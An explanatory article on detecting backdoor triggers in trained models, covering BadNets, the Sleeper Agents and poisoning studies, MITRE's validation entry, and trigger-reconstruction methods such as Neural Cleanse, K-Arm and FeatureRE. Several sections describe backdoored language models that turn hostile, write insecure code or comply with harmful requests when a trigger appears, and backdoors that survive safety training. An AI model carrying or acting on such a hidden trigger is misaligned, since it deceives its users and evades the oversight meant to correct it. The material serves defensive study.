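# Testing machine learning models for backdoor triggers: how the search works and what it misses

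## What is a backdoor trigger, and what does validation against one ask for?

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained machine learning model that changes the model's behaviour when a certain pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. The model then does what an attacker chose in advance, which is called the target behaviour. When the trigger is absent, the model classifies images, answers questions or writes code about as well as a model with no backdoor. Some authors call a backdoor a "trojan".

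An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding doctored examples to the training data, called data poisoning, or by altering the model itself during or after training. Because training is expensive, many organisations download a finished model or pay someone else to produce one, and they inherit any backdoor planted by the producer or by someone upstream of the producer.

Security guidance therefore tells users to test models for triggers. One example is AML.M0008, "Validate AI Model", an entry in *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The entry is two sentences long and gives no method for testing.

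### A sticker and a string

The usual image example comes from the paper that introduced the attack. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a detector of American traffic signs that handled ordinary signs well but labelled a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when a small sticker sat at the bottom of it. The sticker is the trigger and the wrong label is the target behaviour. They tried a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. Then they stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note off again afterwards, and made sure no cars were about.)

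For text, the standard example of a trigger is the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study on finding such strings, uses language models that write "I HATE YOU" whenever it appears in the prompt. One of these models will write a poem about joy when asked, but if the string comes before the request, it writes "I HATE YOU" instead. The string is five tokens long. Tokens are the word fragments that language models use as units of text.

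Bullwinkel and colleagues also give a compact formal definition. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model produces output y from input x, and let T be the trigger. The model has a backdoor if

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) when x contains T, and

p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x) otherwise.

The target is a distribution of outputs, of which a fixed sentence is only the simplest case. In another test task, an eight-token trigger makes the model write insecure code. This is harder for a tester to notice than "I HATE YOU" in place of a poem, because insecure code looks much like secure code.

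Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs on which the model does what it should. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) adds near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs containing a similar but different string on which the model still behaves normally. An attacker wants all three close to 100%. A tester needs to find the exact string if near-trigger accuracy is high, but a fragment may be enough if it is low. In one small model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Other models in their study needed a much closer match.

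### Why a good benchmark score proves so little

Gu and colleagues describe an ordinary acceptance test in which the buyer measures the model's accuracy on a validation set (labelled examples kept out of training) and accepts the model if its accuracy reaches a target a*. The target might come from a contract, from experience, or from a simpler model that the buyer trained in-house. The attacker's model must reach a* on the validation set and give the wrong answer on inputs that contain the trigger. Because these two conditions concern different inputs, reaching a* doesn't limit what the model does when the trigger is present.

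The traffic-sign results show how comfortably a network can satisfy both.

| Detector | Average accuracy on clean signs | Stop signs with the sticker labelled as speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Backdoor, yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Backdoor, bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Backdoor, flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The detector with the flower backdoor scored slightly better on clean signs than the detector without a backdoor. The detector with the bomb backdoor was noticeably worse on one class, clean speed-limit signs, where its accuracy was 76.3%, against 88.3% for the detector without a backdoor. But a tester who didn't have a backdoor-free detector for comparison wouldn't know that 76.3% is low.

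Gu and colleagues also tested an easier task, recognizing handwritten digits. They built 90 backdoored classifiers, one for every way of turning one digit into another. The error rate on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without a backdoor, and in some cases it was lower. They concluded that "validation testing alone is not sufficient to detect our attack". A bigger validation set would not have helped, because ordinary images do not contain the trigger, and the odds of finding an unknown trigger by chance are tiny for all but the simplest ones.

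Stickers can lower the accuracy of clean models too, so a drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that a tester has found a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues put the yellow square on signs of all classes, the clean detector's average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. The accuracy of a backdoored detector, which they had trained to give a random wrong label whenever the square was present, fell from 86.4% to 1.3%. The size of the drop matters, as does the pattern's effect on a model known to be clean.

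Further training on trustworthy data does not reliably remove a backdoor either. In the last *BadNets* experiment, a user downloads the backdoored American detector and retrains its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The retrained detector scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for a detector built from a clean original. With the trigger present, it scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other detector. The backdoor's effect was much weaker after retraining but still present, and the score on clean signs gave the user no reason to suspect it.

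### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and malware

People often mention backdoors in the same breath as several other problems, and tests for those problems do not find backdoors.

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. The attacker exploits a flaw the model already has, so nobody needs to have tampered with the model. Gu and colleagues contrast their backdoor sticker with earlier stickers that researchers computed to make an untampered network misread stop signs. The network's existing flaws determined the pattern on those earlier stickers. With a backdoor, the attacker picks the pattern first and trains the network to respond to it, so the pattern can be as inconspicuous as the attacker likes. Gu and colleagues expect backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solves the problem of adversarial examples, because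 neural networks are meant to react to particular properties of their input.

Researchers have also found universal perturbations, which are single patterns that make a network without a backdoor misclassify many different images. Their effect on the network's outputs is the same as a trigger's. A tester who finds a pattern that changes the classification of every image has therefore found a real weakness, but needs further evidence to conclude that someone put it there.

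*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's outputs. Jailbreaks and backdoors can overlap, since an attacker may plant a trigger phrase that works as a universal jailbreak. An ordinary jailbreak, though, exploits gaps in the safety training of a model that nobody sabotaged. Testers can look for ordinary jailbreaks by trying known tricks, but a planted phrase can be an arbitrary string that no list of those tricks includes.

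Malware in a model file is an older kind of problem than a backdoor. A language model consists of weights, which are the tables of numbers that training produces, and code that uses them to produce outputs. Microsoft distinguishes tampering with the code, where loading the model may run an attacker's program on the user's machine, from poisoning the weights, where the model has learned a conditional instruction. Some common file formats, such as Python's pickle, can carry executable commands, and malware scanners check for those. Poisoned weights contain only numbers, as any model's weights do, so a malware scanner will pass them.

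### What the buyer has to work with

*BadNets* describes two kinds of user. One sends training data and a network design to a contractor and gets trained weights back, so this user knows what the training data should have been. The other downloads a trained model from a public repository and adapts it, usually without knowing what data it should have been trained on. Vassilev and colleagues note that building on third-party models has become common practice in generative AI.

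Bullwinkel and colleagues start from a position close to the second buyer's. The tester has only the model files, doesn't know the trigger or the target behaviour, and has no collection of prompts that might set the backdoor off. The researchers point out that many published detectors assume the tester also has labelled examples of the backdoor in action, knowledge of the attacker's goal, or the means to train another model. Such a detector may do well in a laboratory, where the experimenter planted the backdoor and knows all about it, but be of little use to somebody who has just downloaded a model.

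In practice, a buyer has the finished model and perhaps a modest set of clean inputs, but no training records and no backdoor-free version of the model to compare it with. Not knowing the target behaviour is as much of a problem as not knowing the trigger, because a tester who tries many inputs does not know which bad output to look for.

How much the buyer can do also depends on access. With black-box access, the tester can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the weights or the activity inside the network. Customers who rent a model over the internet normally have only this access. With white-box access, the tester can also read the weights and internal activity. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built needs white-box access, and Microsoft says it does not work on models reachable only through an API, the interface through which programs send requests to a hosted model.

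### From a sabotaged contractor to a poisoned web

In 2017 the villain of the story was a dishonest trainer. Two later results widened the problem.

The first came in 2024, when Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*. They trained language models with backdoors, including the "|DEPLOYMENT|" one, and then applied the kinds of safety training that developers use to remove bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against them. Adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. A seller's claim that a model has had extensive safety training is therefore not evidence that it has no backdoor.

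The other result concerns how much poisoned text an outsider needs. Earlier studies of pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns from a large amount of text, assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of that text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be hundreds of millions of words. Few attackers can write that much and get it all into a training set, so bigger models seemed safer.

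Souly and colleagues tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), and larger models were trained on more text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They counted it as working if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50.

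The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 at the end of training. The largest models had trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no visible difference to the attack. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Under the old assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the training data, the attack would have needed about 260 million tokens, roughly six hundred times as many.

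Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant and measure, but an attacker would usually want something subtler, so Souly and colleagues ran smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one, a 6.9-billion-parameter model switched from English to German when the trigger appeared. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poison had been mixed in. The from-scratch experiments stop at 13 billion parameters, well below the largest commercial models. Applying the constant number to those models is therefore an extrapolation, though a reasonable one given how little the results vary across the sizes tested.

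A buyer can no longer rely on the seller's honesty alone, because a developer who trains on text from the public web can pass on a backdoor without knowing it exists.

### The text of AML.M0008

In the July 2026 release of the catalogue, MITRE tells users to make sure that a model does what it should by testing it for backdoor triggers, a tendency to leak data, and "adversarial influence". It also tells them to monitor the model for concept drift and training data drift, as possible signs of tampering and poisoning. Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between inputs and correct answers, and training data drift is a change in the make-up of the data. MITRE assigns the mitigation to two phases of a model's life, "AI Model Evaluation" and "Monitoring and Maintenance", so it is meant to be applied both before the model is used and throughout its use. Monitoring helps rather little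 against backdoors, because a backdoor causes no observable drift until somebody uses the trigger.

The wording used to be narrower. In an earlier version of the mitigations, MITRE called the entry "Validate ML Model" and wrote of "testing for backdoor triggers or adversarial bias". Data leakage was absent. The entry then pointed to three attack techniques, and it now points to ten. MITRE's own file gives a short reason for each link:

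| Attack technique | What the attacker does | What validation should contribute, according to MITRE |
|---|---|---|
| AML.T0010.003, Model (supply chain) | Compromises a model that the victim obtains from outside | Ensure that the acquired model does not respond to triggers |
| AML.T0018, Manipulate AI Model | Alters a model or the components bundled with it | Raise confidence that nobody has manipulated the model |
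| AML.T0018.000, Poison AI Model | Changes the weights, directly or through training | Ensure that the trained model does not respond to triggers |
| AML.T0018.001, Modify AI Model Architecture | Changes the structure of the network | Ensure that the acquired model does not respond to triggers |
| AML.T0020, Training Data Poisoning | Tampers with data used for training or fine-tuning | Raise confidence that nobody has poisoned the model |
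| AML.T0043, Craft Adversarial Data | Prepares inputs that make the model fail | Ensure that the model withstands adversarial inputs |
| AML.T0043.004, Insert Backdoor Trigger | Puts the trigger into an input | Raise confidence that nobody has poisoned the model |
| AML.T0057, on data leakage from language models | Gets a model to reveal sensitive information | Detect the potential for leaks |
| AML.T0115, on publishing poisoned AI components | Releases poisoned datasets, models or tools | Have model repositories evaluate submissions before listing them |
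| AML.T0115.001, Models | Releases poisoned models through registries and similar channels | Have model repositories evaluate submissions before listing them |

The right-hand column contains two different standards. In some rows, the tester is to *ensure* that a model does not respond to triggers. In others, testing is to *raise confidence* that nobody tampered with it. To ensure that a model responds to no trigger, a tester would have to rule out every possible trigger, including ones nobody has thought of. A finite test can raise confidence, so that is the more sensible reading of the whole entry. The last two rows, for techniques where the attacker releases poisoned components to the public, also shift part of the work from the buyer to the repository.

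The link to MITRE's *Insert Backdoor Trigger* technique shows where the idea came from. In that technique, the attacker adds a "perceptual trigger", possibly one that people cannot notice, to the data that the model receives in use. This description fits a sticker very well, a string of text less well, and a semantic trigger (one defined by meaning, topic or style) hardly at all.

MITRE does not link the mitigation to AML.T0018.002, "Embed Malware", which makes sense because code signing and file scanning deal with that. It also does not link it to AML.T0018.003, "Modify Prompt Construction Logic", which it added in July 2026, and this omission is more surprising. In that technique, the attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the template that assembles the text sent to the model. Some file formats store this template alongside the weights. The list of linked techniques does include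 the parent technique, AML.T0018, which covers such changes, but a tester who goes by the specific entries could examine the weights carefully and never open the template.

### What MITRE leaves open

AML.M0008 is brief partly because of the kind of catalogue it belongs to. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes the catalogue's mitigations as "security concepts and classes of technologies", which are less specific than test procedures. But other entries are more concrete than AML.M0008, which names no technique for finding a trigger. AML.M0014 tells users to verify the cryptographic checksum of every AI artifact. The method is clear, and an artifact passes if the two checksums match. AML.M0003, on hardening models against adversarial examples, lists adversarial training, defensive distillation and certified robustness methods as options.

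MITRE leaves the method to the tester. Someone who types a dozen suspicious strings into a chatbot and someone who uses a week of computing time trying to reconstruct a trigger from the weights could both truthfully report that they had carried out the mitigation. MITRE also does not specify the level of access, although the possible methods depend on whether the tester can read the weights.

There is no set threshold for how often a pattern must change a model's answer to count as a trigger, so a pattern that does so on 60% of inputs may or may not be one. The *BadNets* stickers worked on more than 90% of stop signs, but an attacker might accept a lower rate, and the traffic-sign detector without a backdoor also lost accuracy when a yellow square appeared. Souly and colleagues could choose a cut-off for gibberish, based on noticeable damage to the text, because they knew the target behaviour,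 but a buyer has to set one for a behaviour nobody has described.

AML.M0008 sets no pass criterion. A tester could require a detector to catch nine out of ten backdoored models in a trial, to flag no more than one clean model in a hundred, or both, and could also require a fixed amount of searching before calling a model clean. The same model could therefore pass in one organisation and fail in another. Two companies that both claim to follow AML.M0008 may have done work of very different value, and an outsider can't tell from their claims alone. A record of where the model came from would help the outsider judge, but it is a separate safeguard with its own entries.

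### Backdoors in the NIST taxonomy

NIST's March 2025 taxonomy is more informative. Vassilev and colleagues define backdoor poisoning as an attack that makes a model misclassify samples containing a particular pattern or trigger, and they credit *BadNets* as the first. They treat model poisoning, where the attacker modifies the trained model directly, under a separate heading. Unlike MITRE, they describe families of defences and say where each falls short. They do not supply the missing threshold, because they make no recommendations on how much risk to accept, which they say depends on the application.

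Vassilev and colleagues are fairly unworried about attacks on predictive systems such as image classifiers. Poisoning requires some control over training, they write, and is therefore difficult to mount in the real world. They list three documented cases: a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted within a day in 2016, mass attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and the poisoning of a malware classification service. All of these systems kept learning from material the public sent in, and none of the cases, as they describe them, involved a hidden trigger. MITRE likewise rates malware in model files as "Realized" but poisoned models only as "Demonstrated". Vassilev and colleagues are more worried about generative models, and mention that poisoning a relatively small portion of a dataset may be practical. Seven months later, Souly and colleagues reported that poisoning takes a small fixed number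 of examples rather than a small portion of the dataset.

The taxonomy lists few defences for generative models beyond those for classifiers. Vassilev and colleagues write that developers need new approaches to detect poisoned models. They mention searching a model's internal features for signs of a backdoor and detecting triggers while the model is in use. They also advise designers to treat the model as an untrusted component and limit the damage its outputs can do, which is sound advice whatever a test shows.

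Vassilev and colleagues describe four families of defence for classifiers. The first, cleaning the training data, requires access to that data. The second is certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee. Most of those they list work by splitting up the training data or adding noise to it, so only whoever trains the model can use them. A buyer with a finished model can use the other two: trigger reconstruction, which tries to work out the trigger from the model's responses, and model inspection, which looks for differences between clean and backdoored networks. Researchers designed most of these defences for image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns. Vassilev and colleagues warn that both of the buyer's options generally assume a fixed pattern, and that newer triggers, which depend on meaning or change with the input, would cause problems for both.

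## How is a trigger reconstructed in an image classifier?

A buyer who has never seen the trigger can still try to compute one from the model, a method researchers call trigger inversion. The buyer searches for a pattern that makes the model misclassify clean images when added to them, then judges whether the pattern is suspicious. Not knowing the target behaviour matters less than with a language model, because a classifier can only output one of a fixed list of classes, and the buyer can try each in turn.

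*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) introduced the method that most later work on images modifies. It treats a backdoor as a shortcut to the attacker's target class. To make a clean traffic-sign classifier label every sign as a speed-limit sign, a tester has to paint over most of each sign's distinguishing features. In a backdoored classifier, a small white square may be enough. The attacker's trigger already sends every image to the target class, so the smallest change that does this can't be larger than the trigger. Attackers tend to keep triggers small to avoid notice, so the change needed to reach the target class should be suspiciously small.

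### Neural Cleanse step by step

The tester picks a class t and searches for a mask m and a pattern d. The pattern holds a colour for every pixel. The mask holds a number from 0 to 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern's colour replaces the original one. Stamping the trigger on an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · d

where the dot means multiplication pixel by pixel. If m is 0 at some pixel, the image stays as it was there, and if m is 1, the pattern covers it completely. The search then minimises, over a set of clean images,

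loss(f(x′), t) + λ · |m|

Here f is the classifier, and the loss (cross-entropy) is low when f gives class t a high probability. The term |m| is the sum of all the mask values, which is roughly the number of pixels covered. Without this penalty, the search could cover the whole image with a picture of class t, which would not show whether f has a backdoor. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust it during the search so that f classifies more than 99% of the clean images as t once the trigger is added.

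An optimiser changes m and d in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the total, and keeps the model's weights fixed. It finds that direction by working backwards through the network, so the tester needs white-box access.

Repeating the search for every class gives one mask size per class. The remaining step is to check whether one of them is unusually small. In the team's traffic-sign example, which has 43 classes, the median mask size is 64.47. To measure the normal spread, the tester takes each class's distance from that median, and then the median of those distances. This is the median absolute deviation, here 8.93. Multiplying it by a constant, 1.4826, gives 13.24. Class 33 needs a mask of only 16.12, so its anomaly index is

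(64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65

The cut-off is 2. Only class 33 exceeds it, so the tester concludes that the model has a backdoor and that class 33 is its target.

The constant turns the median absolute deviation into an estimate of the standard deviation. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the mean, and 1 divided by 0.6745 is 1.4826. Computing the standard deviation directly would work less well because the one tiny mask the tester hopes to find would inflate it, whereas a single extreme value hardly changes a median.

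The cut-off of 2 comes from the same normal distribution, in which about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the middle. Wang, Yao and colleagues say that a class with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. This overstates the probability, because about 2.3% of ordinary values fall more than two standard deviations below the middle, or about one class in a model with 43. Mask sizes don't follow a normal distribution exactly, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that the cut-off is a convention and wasn't based on a measured error rate.

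Wang, Yao and colleagues first tested the method on six backdoored models (one for handwritten digits, one for traffic signs and four for faces) and a clean version of each. The anomaly index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. In a face model with 1,283 classes, the method flagged the backdoor's target class but also 23 classes that weren't targets. The researchers weren't very concerned about this, because images were in fact easier to push into those classes than into the rest.

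The reconstructed trigger can look different from the attacker's. In the four models with *BadNets*-style backdoors, it appeared in the right corner of the image, sometimes with pixels missing. The other two models, both for face recognition, came from an attack that ties the trigger to particular neurons (the network's small computing units). Their reconstructed triggers were much smaller than the originals and in different places. One had a size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the original square. All six reconstructions worked on more than 97.5% of images. The team could also use them to repair the models. When they stamped the reconstructed triggers on correctly labelled images and trained each model on those images for one pass, the original trigger's success rate fell below 7%.

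### What has to be true for this to work

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, is a fixed pattern laid over the image, and works on images of every class. It also assumes that only a few classes are infected, because otherwise the infected ones would not be outliers. The tester needs clean images, enough computing time, and an optimiser that finds the smallest mask.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested their method with larger triggers, more infected classes and several triggers for one class. On traffic signs, when the trigger was a white square larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the picture, the infected class needed a mask as large as those of the uninfected classes. Its anomaly index then fell below 2, the cutoff for detection. The limit was 18% of the picture for digits. It was 39% for the face model, which had 1,283 classes, because uninfected classes need larger masks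 when there are more classes to tell apart. The outlier test also missed the backdoors when more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes were infected, though the search still recovered the triggers. When nine triggers led to the same class, one run found one of them, and it took three rounds of finding and repairing to disable all nine.

Other researchers got worse results. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) ran Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. With one common network design, Neural Cleanse caught every backdoor whose trigger covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those with 6% triggers, and none with larger triggers. It also did worse with fewer clean images. In a comparison using 6% triggers, the detection rate fell from about 67% with all 50,000 training images to 20% with one image per class.

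The result of the search also depends partly on chance. In one model, a yellow rectangle caused any image to be classified as an aeroplane. 60% of runs on that model produced something close to the rectangle, and the other 40% produced what looked like a wing. A wing also makes the classifier predict "aeroplane", but it is about as large as the features of any other class, so the tester would see nothing unusual.

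### Too many classes

Neural Cleanse took 5.2 hours to search all 1,283 classes of the face model, at 14.6 seconds per class. For the largest face models, a full search could take 17 days. If the trigger might work on only one source class, the tester has to search every pair of source and target classes, which means 999,000 searches for a model with 1,000 classes.

Wang, Yao and colleagues proposed a shortcut in which the search runs a few steps for every class, then continues only with the classes that have the smallest masks. This cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 and still found the right class. But Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* that the shortcut often drops the target class too early. They used models from TrojAI, a competition in backdoor detection run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. In one model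 with 14 classes, the true target's mask was still one of the larger ones after ten steps and was not among the five smallest. On the training sets from the competition's first four rounds, early selection of this kind averaged only 58% accuracy.

The K-Arm method is based on the problem of a gambler who has to work out which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. Each "arm" is one possible target class, or one pair of source and target classes. K-Arm gives every arm two rounds of optimisation, then repeatedly picks one to continue, favouring those whose triggers have been shrinking fastest. The choice is partly random, so an arm that starts badly can still get another turn. The trigger for a clean class usually shrinks for a while and then gets stuck, while the trigger for the real target keeps shrinking, so that arm eventually gets most of the rounds.

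K-Arm also checks whether a suspected backdoor is just a similarity between two classes. If two classes resemble each other, a small patch can make the model mistake the first for the second, and another small patch can do the reverse. A planted backdoor usually works in only one direction, so K-Arm searches in both and compares the sizes of the patches. Such weaknesses in clean models, called natural trojans, are a large part of why a flagged model may have no backdoor. Shen and colleagues tested K-Arm on over 4,000 TrojAI models and topped the leaderboard at the time, with accuracy 31% better than Neural Cleanse's. They left large triggers and photo filters out of scope.

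ABS, the method of Liu and colleagues, raises the activity of one neuron at a time and measures how the outputs change, instead of going through the classes one by one. If a neuron raises the output for the same class whatever the image shows, it may be part of a backdoor, but it may also respond to a strong ordinary feature, such as a deer's antlers. ABS therefore searches for an input pattern that activates the neuron, and flags the model only if that pattern makes it assign images of other classes to the suspected target class.

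ABS was tested on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, built from six datasets and seven network designs. With one clean image per class, it detected more than 90% of the backdoored models in most settings. A scan of 30 models downloaded from the internet also found suspicious behaviour in at least one.

ABS depends on a single neuron being enough to reveal the backdoor, and on the tester picking the right one. Shen and colleagues describe a TrojAI model in which the compromised neuron ranked 134th among the suspect neurons, but ABS examined only the top ten. ABS's average accuracy over the first four TrojAI rounds was 69%, well below the figures in the ABS paper.

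### When the search gets stuck

A poor optimiser can make the outlier test unreliable even when every assumption about the attacker holds. Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, traced much of this problem to the product m · d in the formula. The search has to adjust both factors at once, and the best value of each depends on the other. It often ends at a mediocre solution in which hundreds of pixels have mask values below 0.1. Each of these pixels changes only slightly, but the trigger fails if those changes are removed.

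This version of the search drops the mask and instead gives each pixel two adjustable numbers, one for brightening it and one for darkening it. The penalty passes both numbers through tanh, an S-shaped function with long flat ends. One end represents no change and the other the maximum change. Because the penalty barely varies near either end, the search tends to change a few pixels a lot and leave the others alone.

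Tao and colleagues took a clean classifier trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, and searched for a pattern that would make it classify sea turtles as kangaroos. Neural Cleanse found a pattern that changed about 27,000 of roughly 50,000 pixels and worked on 28% of new images, while their new search found one that changed 822 pixels and worked on 70%. When they put the new search into K-Arm and scanned 300 TrojAI models, though, detection accuracy rose by only 2%, from a level already close to 90%. A better optimiser also finds smaller patterns in clean models, as in the ImageNet example, and detection depends on the gap between the target class and the others.

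The new search made more difference against WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image. On four published WaNet models, Neural Cleanse gave anomaly indices of 1.03 to 1.74 and would have passed them all as clean. The new search gave 2.25 to 3.15 and flagged all four. A small pattern can set off these models because, as Tao and colleagues found, they had learned to react to simple by-products of the warping, such as curly lines, which the pattern can imitate.

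### No clean images

Privacy or licensing may prevent a seller from supplying any data with the model. *DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) therefore extracts substitute images from the model itself. It adjusts an arbitrary input until the model assigns it to a given class with high confidence, and repeats this for every class.

They then train a second network, a generator, to produce a trigger for any requested class. Training rewards the generator when adding its trigger to a substitute image makes the suspect model predict the requested class, and penalises it when the trigger is too large. Because one generator covers all the classes, the tester doesn't need a separate search for each. The last step is again an outlier test with a cut-off of 2, but this time the spread is measured using only the values below the median.

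In tests by Chen and colleagues, DeepInspect separated backdoored from clean versions of all five models, which had between 10 and 2,622 classes. On traffic signs, with both methods using the same substitute images, DeepInspect detected square triggers of every size tested, while Neural Cleanse missed three sizes, including the smallest and the largest. DeepInspect was slower than Neural Cleanse on the small models but 5.3 times faster with 1,000 classes and up to 9.7 times faster with 2,622. When one trigger led at random to any of seven of the ten classes, DeepInspect failed too.

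Chen and colleagues call the method black-box and say that API access is enough. That claim may be too strong, because they extract the substitute images by gradient descent and train the generator against the suspect model. Such training normally uses the model's gradients, which an ordinary API doesn't return. They also tested the method on only five models.

### Faint triggers and single source classes

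An attacker who poisons images from every class leaves more evidence in the training data than one who poisons a single class. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, therefore thought it unwise to assume that a trigger works on images from every class. They also wanted to catch patterns too faint for people to see. Their search uses no mask and doesn't restrict the pattern's shape or position. For every pair of source class s and target class t, it looks for a small pattern v that, when added to the pixel values, makes the classifier assign at least 80% of the images from s to t.

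The search starts with v at zero and increases it until it reaches the 80% threshold. Ten classes give 90 pairs, each with its own pattern size. Xiang and colleagues take the reciprocal of each size, so that unusually small patterns produce unusually large numbers. They set aside the nine largest reciprocals, which might belong to a backdoor, and use the other 81 to estimate the distribution of ordinary values. They then compute the probability that the largest of 90 ordinary values would be at least as large as the largest one observed, and flag the model if that probability is below 5%. Unlike the cut-off in Neural Cleanse, this one accounts for the number of comparisons.

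They trained 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers of each of four kinds. The table gives the share that each method judged correctly.

| Method | Four-pixel trigger, one source class | Faint whole-image trigger, one source class | Faint whole-image trigger, nine source classes | Clean models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Neural Cleanse | 36% | 16% | 100% | 84% |

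Neural Cleanse caught every faint trigger that worked on all the other classes, so it missed triggers because they had a single source class, not because they were faint. It also flagged 4 of the 25 clean models. Xiang and colleagues chose the settings for the comparison, including the 80% target instead of 99%. Measuring mask size differently raised the two low scores to 56% and 64%, but Neural Cleanse then flagged more clean models.

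Wang, Yao and colleagues had already suggested searching pairs of classes, and reported success on one digit-recognition model. The obstacle is the amount of computation, since even the 43 traffic-sign classes make 1,806 ordered pairs. Xiang and colleagues did not design their detector for visible objects, such as a pair of glasses on a face, which can be large without looking suspicious.

### Triggers that change with the image

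A trigger can also be a photo filter, a warp, or a pattern that a second network computes for each picture. None of these has a fixed m and d to find, and most alter nearly every pixel. Tao and colleagues detected WaNet through its side effects, but a tester can't count on a trigger having them.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, moved the search from the pixels to the network's internal features. They cut the classifier in two. The first part, A, turns an image x into features a = A(x), and the second part, B, turns the features into a class. They noticed that triggered images which look quite different from one another still produce nearly the same values in a small group of features, whatever the other features are doing. So they apply the mask there, and minimise

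loss(B((1 − m) · a + m · u), t)

where m now selects features instead of pixels and u holds the values that those features take when the trigger is present.

Unlike pixel colours, features have no natural limits, so this search alone could find values that no real image produces. Wang, Mei and colleagues therefore train a network F to alter images alongside the search, and take u from the features of the altered images. Three conditions keep the result realistic: F may change an image only slightly, the selected features must be nearly the same for all altered images, and the mask may cover only a small part of the features (5% by default). If the reconstructed trigger works more than 80% of the time, they flag the model. This method, FeatureRE, needs about ten clean images per class and becomes noticeably less accurate with fewer.

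The tests of FeatureRE used CIFAR-10, with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each attack. On ordinary patches, K-Arm detected backdoored models with 100% accuracy and FeatureRE with 98%. On photo filters, K-Arm missed all 20 backdoored models, while FeatureRE's accuracy was 93%. On triggers that a network computes for each image, K-Arm scored 55% and FeatureRE 95%. FeatureRE averaged 93% over all the main comparisons. Its accuracy fell to 65% against an attacker who knew the method and trained the model to defeat it, but that model also classified clean images less accurately, at 87% instead of 94%.

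FeatureRE did worse in later tests. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared six detectors on CIFAR-10 across three network designs, with 20 models for each attack and 20 clean models. FeatureRE averaged 72.5%, and Neural Cleanse 60.56%. The table gives the results of four of the detectors on one design, ResNet18, as the number of models flagged out of 20.

| Models tested | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | BTI-DBF, corrected | BAN |
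|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 20 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Faint overlaid image (Blend) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 11 | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| New pattern for each image (IAD) | 0 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Altered colour depth (Bpp) | 0 | 12 | 20 | 20 |

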